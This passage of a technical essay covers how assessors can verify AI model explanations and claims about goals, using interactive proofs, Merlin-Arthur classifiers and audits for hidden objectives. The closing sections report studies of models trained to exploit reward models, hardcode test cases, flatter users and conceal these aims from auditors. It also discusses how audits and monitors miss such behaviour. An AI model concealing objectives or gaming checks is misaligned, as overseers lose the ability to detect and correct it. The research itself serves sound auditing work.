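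Training a network to produce explanations creates a similar risk. If training replaces every unselected word with a blank, a self-explaining network could learn to keep the first word of a favourable review and the second word of an unfavourable one, so that the position of the remaining word encodes the classification. That word would be sufficient when all the others are blank, but it would be unrelated to why the network classified the full review as it did. Random or adversarial replacements make such a code harder to learn, because the network cannot easily tell which words are original.

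Weight sparsity is harder to exploit in this way, because a connection with zero weight carries no information. But sparsity doesn't limit how much information each remaining connection carries. The narrow networks described earlier could store all of a formula's variables in a single number.

### What an assessor should measure

For a model trained to be explainable, an assessor should ask for:

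- its results on the tasks it will perform, compared with those of an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation
- the share of its explanations that a verifier proved, listed separately from those that only survived attacks and those whose checks timed out
- how much of the behaviour survives when the explained part is removed (in one of Korznikov and colleagues' examples, removing an 11-neuron circuit left a fifth of the original probability of the word "eat")
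- the size and accuracy of the circuits that the same search finds for a nonsense task and in a network with random weights
- the spread of results when researchers repeat the search from different random starts and test the circuits on unfamiliar kinds of input
- for a stand-in, the largest disagreement with the deployed model that an adversarial search could find, and any proven limit on it
- a record of the failures that researchers predicted from the explanation before testing for them, including the predictions that turned out to be wrong

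## Checking an explanation that someone else supplies

A developer usually has more computing power than an outside assessor and knows the model better, so the developer could find an explanation and the assessor would only have to check it. The assessor wouldn't need to know whether the developer found it through a clever search, months of computing or luck.

How much this helps depends on what the developer supplies. A counterexample always takes little computation to check. If someone supplies a request that makes the password agent leak, the assessor only has to run the agent on that request once. A circuit for a single output also takes little computation to check, because the assessor runs the circuit and the model once each, although Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit of this kind is NP-complete.

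Comparing a circuit with the agent on a few requests takes little compute, but it proves little. A circuit that outputs "refuse" whatever the request says will match the agent on every request that the agent refuses. The assessor can catch this circuit by adding a request that the agent accepts, but ruling out every such shortcut means checking the circuit on all inputs, which is coNP-complete. Checking a sufficient reason is also coNP-complete, even when the developer names the exact features. The developer might supply a written proof, but if NP and coNP differ, some true claims have no short proof.

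### Random questions instead of a long proof

An interactive proof can establish such a claim without a long written proof. The prover claims that something is true, and may have unlimited computing power and every reason to lie. The verifier is a fast algorithm that asks the prover random questions and then accepts or rejects. (A neural network verifier is something different, a program that looks for the whole proof itself.) An interactive proof has two properties:

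- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability, whatever its strategy.

The running example f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ outputs 0 at (0,0,0). Suppose a developer claims that {x₃} is a sufficient reason for this output. As the first section showed, the claim is false. With x₃ at 0, f equals x₁ × x₂, so the developer is claiming that x₁x₂ adds up to 0 over the four completions. The real total is 1. The assessor can expose the lie with a method called the sum-check protocol, in which all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101:

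1. The assessor asks for the total over x₂ alone, as a formula in x₁. The correct formula is x₁, because x₁ × 0 + x₁ × 1 = x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would contradict the claim, so the developer sends the constant 0 instead.
2. The assessor replaces x₁ with a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The developer's formula now implies that 37x₂ adds up to 0 over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.
3. The assessor asks for the formula in x₂. The correct answer, 37x₂, would again contradict the developer, who sends 0.
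4. The assessor replaces x₂ with another random number, say 58, and calculates 37 × 58, which leaves a remainder of 25. The developer's formula gives 0, so the assessor rejects the claim.

Two different formulas of this kind agree on at most one of the 101 numbers. Whatever false formulas the developer sends, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. A prime larger than 101 reduces this probability. With 100 free features, the assessor needs 100 rounds of questions instead of checking 2¹⁰⁰ completions.

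Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory has an interactive proof (described in *State of the Art Report*, a 2023 survey of verified computation). These problems include all the coNP and Σ₂ᵖ questions about explanations.

However, the protocol saves only the assessor's time. With 100 free features, a developer who answers the first question honestly has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. Interactive proofs are more practical when the developer's solver has already covered every case and the assessor wants to confirm its answer. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach.

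### Spot-checking a developer's test results

For distribution claims, the developer's share of the work is feasible. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which each test is expensive, perhaps because a person has to judge the output. Suppose a developer claims that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, when the true rate is 4%. A simple audit has four steps:

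1. The developer fixes the model.
2. A public lottery draw supplies the random seed for a program that generates 10,000 test requests.
3. The developer runs the model on all of them, has people judge the answers and hands over the results.
4. The assessor picks 150 results at random and repeats those tests.

The 10,000 answers will include about 400 harmful ones. To report only 200, the developer has to falsify about 200 results, or 2% of the total, and 150 random rechecks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In general, if the audit has to detect a difference of g between the claimed and true rates, the developer's work grows with 1/g² and the assessor's only with 1/g. The same method could check how often a circuit disagrees with the model it is supposed to explain.

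The order of the steps matters because a developer who knew the requests in advance could train the model on them. Couteau and colleagues assume the model stays fixed throughout, so their guarantee doesn't cover a developer who changes it after seeing the test set.

Honest judges can also disagree. One version of the protocol allows for this if their average disagreement is less than half of g. If g is two percentage points, they would have to disagree on fewer than 1% of answers, which may be unrealistic for judgments about harm.

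If the requests come from real users, the assessor has to collect the full sample, even though it evaluates only a small part of it. If they come from a generator, the assessor has to produce only the requests it rechecks, but the result applies to real users only if the generated requests resemble theirs.

The method saves little when the claimed rate is close to zero. To confirm that an agent leaks a password less than once in 100,000 requests, the assessor still needs on the order of 100,000 runs, compared with about 300,000 for testing the agent directly.

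### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use provers and a verifier to build a classifier that explains its decisions. It has three parts, usually neural networks:

- **Merlin** sees the whole input and selects a few features that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- **Morgana** also sees the whole input, but selects features that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.
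- **Arthur** receives one selection, without knowing who made it, and either names a class or answers "Don't know".

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code, much as a self-explaining network could use the position of a word. Suppose the task is to distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and all the pictures contain both sea and sky. Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island.

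Morgana can exploit this code by selecting the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select something that appears only in pictures of boats, such as a hull.

In this setting, completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's selection, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. An assessor needs both figures, because an Arthur that always answers "Don't know" has perfect soundness but never names the correct class.

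The protection depends on Arthur judging each selection separately. In debate, a related method, the judge sees both sides' evidence together. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, the inputs are pairs of numbers. One class contains (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and so on, and the other contains (3,2), (5,4) and so on. A 3 in first place occurs once in each class, so it carries no information about the class.

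Merlin can still use it in a debate. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur chooses the largest pair that fits every number shown. For (3,4), Merlin shows the 3, which fits (3,4) and (3,2), and Arthur correctly chooses (3,4). If Morgana adds the 4, Arthur still chooses (3,4). But if Arthur saw only Morgana's 4, which fits (3,4) and (5,4), he would wrongly choose (5,4).

### From two error rates to a guarantee

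The theorem concerns the precision of Merlin's features. Here, a feature's precision is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input Merlin took it from. Let ε_c be the largest share of either class on which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the largest share on which Morgana fools Arthur. For two classes, the average precision is at least

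1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one, which is easy to measure. The other two quantities are harder to establish.

The first, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when a set of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset of 14 pictures, for which κ is 6. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails, and Morgana can exploit it, only on the two pictures that show six objects. But each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is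 50%, no better than chance.

With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness both rise to 99%. An assessor who assumed κ was 1 would calculate a guaranteed precision of 98%, but the true figure is still 50%.

The second quantity, Morgana's relative success rate α, compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. If α is 0.1, Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, so the measured soundness makes Arthur look harder to fool than it is.

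The table applies the formula to two classes of equal size, so identifying the class takes one bit. The last column shows how much of that bit the features are guaranteed to provide on average.

| Completeness | Soundness | κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1 | 1 | 94.0% | 0.67 bits |
| 95% | 99% | 6 | 1 | 89.1% | 0.50 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 6 | 1 | 71.0% | 0.13 bits |
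| 95% | 99% | 6 | 0.1 | 56.3% | 0.01 bits |
| 95% | 99% | 100 | 1 | 43.7% | None |

These are averages, so some features can be much less precise. An average of 94% guarantees a feature with at least 80% precision for only about 70% of inputs.

Nobody can currently confirm that a realistic dataset has a small κ, but κ can't exceed the number of features that Merlin could select from one input. For patches of a fixed size in a 784-pixel image, that number is at most about 784, so a soundness of 99.99% would guarantee a precision of 87%. If Merlin may select any set of pixels, the limit is about 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too large to be useful.

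Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if a dataset contains a deceptive set of features, finding it would be computationally hard for Merlin. If so, that hardness would help the assessor. But a developer who controls the data could plant such a set instead of searching for it.

For small tables of data, the assessor can avoid both quantities by trying every selection Morgana could make. A record with 14 entries has only 3,432 sets of seven. A second theorem then guarantees that Merlin's features determine the class completely, once we leave out the inputs on which Arthur fails. Those inputs are the two crowded pictures in the fish example, but in a safety case they could be the dangerous ones.

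### Tests on census records and digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide discrimination. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one entry per person, and penalised Merlin for showing "sex".

When training ignored soundness, Merlin hid the bias by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When training required soundness of at least 90%, this code stopped working, and with the same penalty Merlin went back to showing "sex". With a larger penalty, Merlin hid "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

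The researchers had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. With those entries included, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. An assessor would see that the decisions depended on marital status but would still have to decide whether that was discrimination.

They also compared the guaranteed precision with the measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9, assuming that κ was not large and that Morgana's success rate was comparable to Merlin's. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured one, as it should be, and close to it when Merlin could show many pixels. The guaranteed precision fell sharply when he could show very few, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. These results support the assumption for two simple tasks but don't establish it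 for others.

### From pixels to concepts

Individual pixels are hard for people to interpret, and large images have too many of them for this kind of training. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) therefore passes each image through a separate network that translates it into a list of concepts. Merlin and Morgana select from this list, and Arthur classifies the image from the selected concepts alone. Arthur is a nonlinear network, so it can handle combinations such as "not" and "good" that an additive model cannot. Turan and colleagues report that, on high-dimensional images, their method outperforms earlier concept-based classifiers and pixel-based versions of the game.

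The guarantee is weaker in practice. Turan and colleagues say that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly requires the same selection of concepts to recur in many images, which rarely happens when each concept is a continuous score. They therefore use the theorem to motivate measuring completeness and soundness, and their experiments do not measure the quantity it guarantees.

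The network that extracts the concepts also takes no part in the game. If it labels a picture of a gun as a tool, Merlin and Morgana both work from the wrong label, and high soundness would not reveal the mistake.

### Models that prove single answers

In all these classifiers, Arthur is a trained network that might have weaknesses nobody has found. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a verifier that people write by hand and prove sound. Its "self-proving" model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. The verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability on every input, whichever model produced it. The model's ability to prove its right answers holds only on average over a distribution of inputs.

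Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 36 and 60. It can prove this by also outputting the equation 12 = 2 × 36 − 60. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 36 and 60 must also divide 2 × 36 − 60, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove that its answers are correct. An online summary of the paper gives a success rate of 96% for one version of the training. This is a small demonstration on a problem that ordinary software solves easily.

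The paper describes two ways to train such a model. In the first, the model imitates recorded conversations that the verifier accepted. In the second, it generates its own conversations, and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which the first can provide.

Amit and colleagues say that others have since applied the second method to full-scale language models, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But a checker can be good enough for training without being sound. For example, a program can pass every test in a training set and still be wrong.

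With a sound verifier, the assessor can avoid having to certify the agent itself. Suppose an agent proposes new firewall rules, and a verifier accepts them only with a proof that no outside computer can reach the password server. If the company never installs rules that the verifier rejects, the assessor can examine the verifier and the installation process instead of the agent. A bad agent would then be useless, but it could not open the server to outsiders by this route.

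This works only for properties that somebody can define precisely enough to check. The proof also covers only the stated property, so the accepted rules could still contain a password in a comment.

### Disclosure and stronger adversaries

To check a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the assessor must be able to run Arthur on any selection of features. The developer must also show that the deployed Arthur receives only Merlin's selection, because Arthur could base its decision on any other information it receives.

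The assessor also needs evidence that the deployed model is the one it tested. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) studies how a client can check that an untrusted server ran the stated model on a request. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes this check from a "proof of learning", which certifies that a model was trained with particular data and settings.

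The developer shouldn't be the only one to supply Morgana, because a weak Morgana makes soundness look better. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors use their own, but the guarantee then depends on the auditor's Morgana being as powerful as the developer's Merlin. An auditor with less computing power could ask for a copy of Merlin and retrain it to mislead Arthur.

A developer that chooses the inputs might also disclose only favourable explanations. If 5% of the explanations are embarrassing and the assessor instead chooses 60 inputs at random, the assessor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

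A list of known failures is easy to check for accuracy but not for completeness. Suppose the developer lists 40 failures, and the assessor independently finds 20, five of which are on the list. This suggests the list covers about a quarter of the failures, so there may be about 160 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both the developer and the assessor tend to find the easiest failures first.

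*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) asks whether a method limits false acceptance for every strategy the prover might use, or only limits the average error over a set of tasks. For the methods here, the answers are:

| Method | Which provers it withstands | Which inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | All | All |
| Cryptographic argument, a weaker kind of interactive proof | All with limited computing power | All |
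| Self-proving model with a sound verifier | All | All, though it may fail to prove some correct answers |
| Spot-checked test results | All, if the model stays fixed | An average over the source of the test requests |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Those comparable to the Morgana in the test | An average over the test data |

The first three rows assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. A person may make mistakes, and repeating the check helps only if those mistakes are independent. The same is true of layers of monitoring.

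For a Merlin-Arthur classifier, a stronger adversary than the one in the test can remove most of the guarantee. In the earlier table, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 lowered the guaranteed precision from 89% to 56% without changing either measured rate. An assessor should therefore remeasure soundness as Morgana gets more computing power. If Morgana fools Arthur on 1% of inputs at first, 2% with ten times the computing power and 4% with a hundred times, the first figure is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

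Even a perfect Morgana can only select features that the input already contains. Someone attacking the password agent can write an entirely new request, which the measured soundness doesn't cover.

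## Judging claims about a model's goals

The methods described so far check what a model outputs, or which features and components produce the output. A goal claim, such as "The agent has no hidden aim that conflicts with its instructions", concerns what the model is trying to bring about. None of the hardness theorems in the earlier sections is about goals. To apply one of them to a goal claim, we need:

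- a precise property that stands for "has goal G"
- a stated set of inputs
- a class of models rich enough to encode hard problems

The question may be easy if the set of inputs is small or the class of models is simple. If the claim covers only 500 listed requests, an assessor can run the model on all 500. If the model is a linear score over binary features, the assessor can find the highest-scoring input by setting each feature to whichever value raises the score more. Multilayer perceptrons are complex enough to make the question hard because they can reproduce any logical formula.

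### Three meanings of "has a goal"

The simplest definition treats a goal as a pattern of behaviour. Suppose we suspect that the password agent is trying to help a rival company, and we can tell whether any given action helps the rival. The claim "No request makes the agent help the rival" then has the same form as "No request makes the agent leak a password", and it is coNP-complete for perceptrons for the same reason. But the definition leaves out part of what people mean by a goal, because an agent could help the rival by mistake.

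Under a second definition, a goal is something represented inside the model that steers its actions. If the agent helps the rival on some request y, we could ask whether there are k neurons that, when set to their activations on y, make the agent help the rival on every request in a list. This is the patched-circuit question from the table of hardness results. Finding the neurons is NP-complete, while checking a proposed set takes one run per request.

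That question only partly captures the idea of a goal. The neurons just before the output would pass the test in any model, because they carry the decision. A better test would require the same neurons to produce different actions in different situations, with each action helping the rival. The existing theorems do not classify that question. A goal could also be spread across more than k neurons.

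Under a third definition, a model's goal is whatever goal best predicts its behaviour when we treat it as an agent. For example, we say that a chess program is trying to win because this predicts its moves well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. To study how hard it is to find such a goal, researchers would have to specify the candidate goals, how competently the model pursues them and how to measure how well each one predicts its behaviour.

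No hardness theorem covers this definition yet, though some versions are clearly easy and others are clearly hard. Comparing 1,000 candidate goals with 10,000 recorded decisions takes only 10 million comparisons. Computing one candidate's exact score over all possible inputs can be #P-complete, because scoring a candidate that always predicts 1 requires counting the inputs for which the model outputs 1. Sampling would give a good estimate of that score.

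A complete account of a model's internal steps might not identify its goal either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the model's own, a stricter test than matching its outputs. They place this property at the algorithm level, so a certifier would still need an argument for inferring the goal from the algorithm.

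### Many goals for one pattern of behaviour

Whichever definition a certifier chooses, the evidence may fit more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for observers who try to work out what a person wants from what the person does. They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner can be rational, biased or hopeless. The pair explains the observed behaviour π if

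p(R) = π.

Their first theorem says that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. If the password agent refuses every request from outside the company, for example, all of these explanations fit:

| What the agent values | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Protecting passwords | Takes the action with the highest score |
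| Leaking passwords | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing | Follows fixed rules |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair of planner and reward function. Given any program for a pair that explains π, a few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward function to get π and then output the pair "follows π, values nothing". This empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few characters, so "protects passwords competently" and "tries to leak passwords but always chooses the worst way" are about equally simple.

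The result has to assume a programming language in which these small changes are short to write, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the empty one because it has to describe every bias in detail. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People use such assumptions when they judge each other, but cannot derive them from observation alone.

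The three explanations in the table predict the same refusals, but the choice between them matters to a certifier when the model changes. If retraining improves the agent's planning, one that values protecting passwords remains safe, while one that was trying and failing to leak them starts to succeed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but an assessor can also examine a network's weights and activations. These might show whether the network scores its options and how it uses the scores. If this evidence has only one reasonable interpretation, it would narrow down the possible planners (the ways the network could turn goals into actions).

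### Many mechanisms for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether internal evidence has only one interpretation. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to test every one of its circuits.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

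They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's internal variables. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The number of explanations increased with the network's size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

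These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. But they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also discuss the view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the model. That may be enough for debugging, but two explanations of an agent's goals that match on every test could still predict different behavior after retraining.

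Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computation. This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' results if one explanation is correct but the usual tests cannot distinguish it from the others. Those tests already check activations as well as outputs, so a certifier would need stricter tests.

One common test, based on the theory of causal abstraction, can find mechanisms even in networks that cannot do the task. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. An "alignment map" determines which changes correspond by translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the theory does not require this.

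*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes, among other technical conditions, that no layer loses information about the input.

Suppose the password agent refuses every request in a test set only because it recognises the test. An algorithm that always refuses outsiders gives the same outputs on that set. If the theorem's conditions hold, some alignment map makes that harmless algorithm match the agent's internals perfectly.

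The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps for language models. They used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, they reached a 100% match with an algorithm for this task even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

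Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, but there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so a linear test could miss a goal. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow. Comparing the model with a random-weight network, as suggested earlier for circuits, would at least expose meaningless matches.

### Why more computing power does not help

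A computationally hard question has a definite answer that takes too long to find. In the three identification problems above, several answers pass the test, so the problems would remain even if P equalled NP. A faster computer would only list the answers sooner. Méloux and colleagues had already counted tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, more powerful maps made the test less informative.

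A certifier needs further evidence or stronger assumptions. For example, training records might show what the developer rewarded, or researchers could assume that the model represents goals linearly. Any such assumption becomes part of the safety case and needs its own support.

### Undecidability and bounded networks

Some people go further and argue that judging a program's goals is impossible in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to every question about what a program computes, except questions whose answer is the same for all programs. Such problems are called undecidable, and no amount of computing time can solve them in general.

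These proofs depend on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A network that accepts at most 1,000 tokens and always stops after a fixed number of steps has finitely many possible prompts. A program could in principle answer any precise question about the network's behaviour by running it on all of them, though this would take too long for any computer to finish.

An agent that can save files, read them later and keep running is closer to a general program. If its storage and running time had no limit, the agent and its files together could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem could apply to them. A developer can make the agent's behaviour decidable again by limiting its storage and number of steps, though checking that behaviour exhaustively would still be infeasible.

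Undecidability also rules out only a method that works for every program, so it may still be possible to prove a property of a particular agent. Like the hardness theorems, it applies to a goal only after someone has defined that goal precisely.

### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers measure how well an audit finds hidden objectives by planting one in a model, as in the team exercise that Amodei described. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

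*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the several techniques the auditors used, which was to inspect the active features of a sparse autoencoder.

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 target models. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model with 70 billion weights, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions:

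- The model learned the behaviour either from example conversations or from documents that described it.
- The researchers then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, and the stronger method also penalised confessions.

The auditing agent chatted with a target model, made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any were right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools. "Many prompts" means a second AI model generated varied prompts for the tool.

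| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| The target continues an answer that the auditor has started, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

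None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, but it did so in 15 with either of two tools that only used prompts.

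Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the auditing agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model with a limited budget for each investigation, so a more capable agent might have made better use of the same tools.

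Most of the planted items are also habits rather than goals. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters users has described its behaviour but has not established what its goals are.

### How planting changes the test

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily others can find it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks each, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of interpretability tools varied greatly with the training method.

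The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into an ordinary stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A fault that arises naturally would come from ordinary training, so success rates for faults added afterwards may be too optimistic. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal in any of the researchers' tests.

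But careless planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some other models in their study had lost the ability to hold a normal conversation. One model's original training had taught it to answer only yes or no, and it could no longer give any reason for its decisions.

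The measured success rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

### From a failed search to a certificate

An audit that finds a hidden objective gives a certifier a reason to reject the model. An audit that finds nothing is like the clean scan in the earlier example, where 200 of every 1,000 models had a fault. Assume that the audit raises no false alarms and has a catch rate like those that Sheshadri and colleagues measured:

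| Audit | Faulty models caught | Faulty models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, averaged over all targets (58%) | 116 of 200 | 84 of 884, or 9.5% |
| All tools, averaged over the hardest targets (22%) | 44 of 200 | 156 of 956, or 16% |

The chance of a fault was 20% before the audit, so on the hardest kind of target a clean result hardly changes it.

The assumption about false alarms is generous, because Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark does not measure them. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses about each, so it would also make ten guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour. The researchers can score the guesses because they know the right answer, but an assessor working on a real model would have to investigate every one.

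Repeating the audit helps only with objectives that it sometimes finds. If an audit has a 1 in 16 chance of finding an objective and the runs are independent, 16 runs have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once, but they also produce 160 guesses to investigate. Extra runs don't help if the agent never proposes the right kind of objective, and they wouldn't reveal a behaviour hidden by the cryptographic methods described earlier.

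To certify that a model has no hidden objective, an assessor would need a definition of "hidden objective" and an argument that covers every form it could take in the model. None of these audits provides either. At most, a clean audit would support a statement such as "This procedure finds 58% of planted behaviours of these 14 kinds, and it found none in this model." Anyone using that result in a safety case would then have to argue that any hidden objective the model might have resembles the planted ones.
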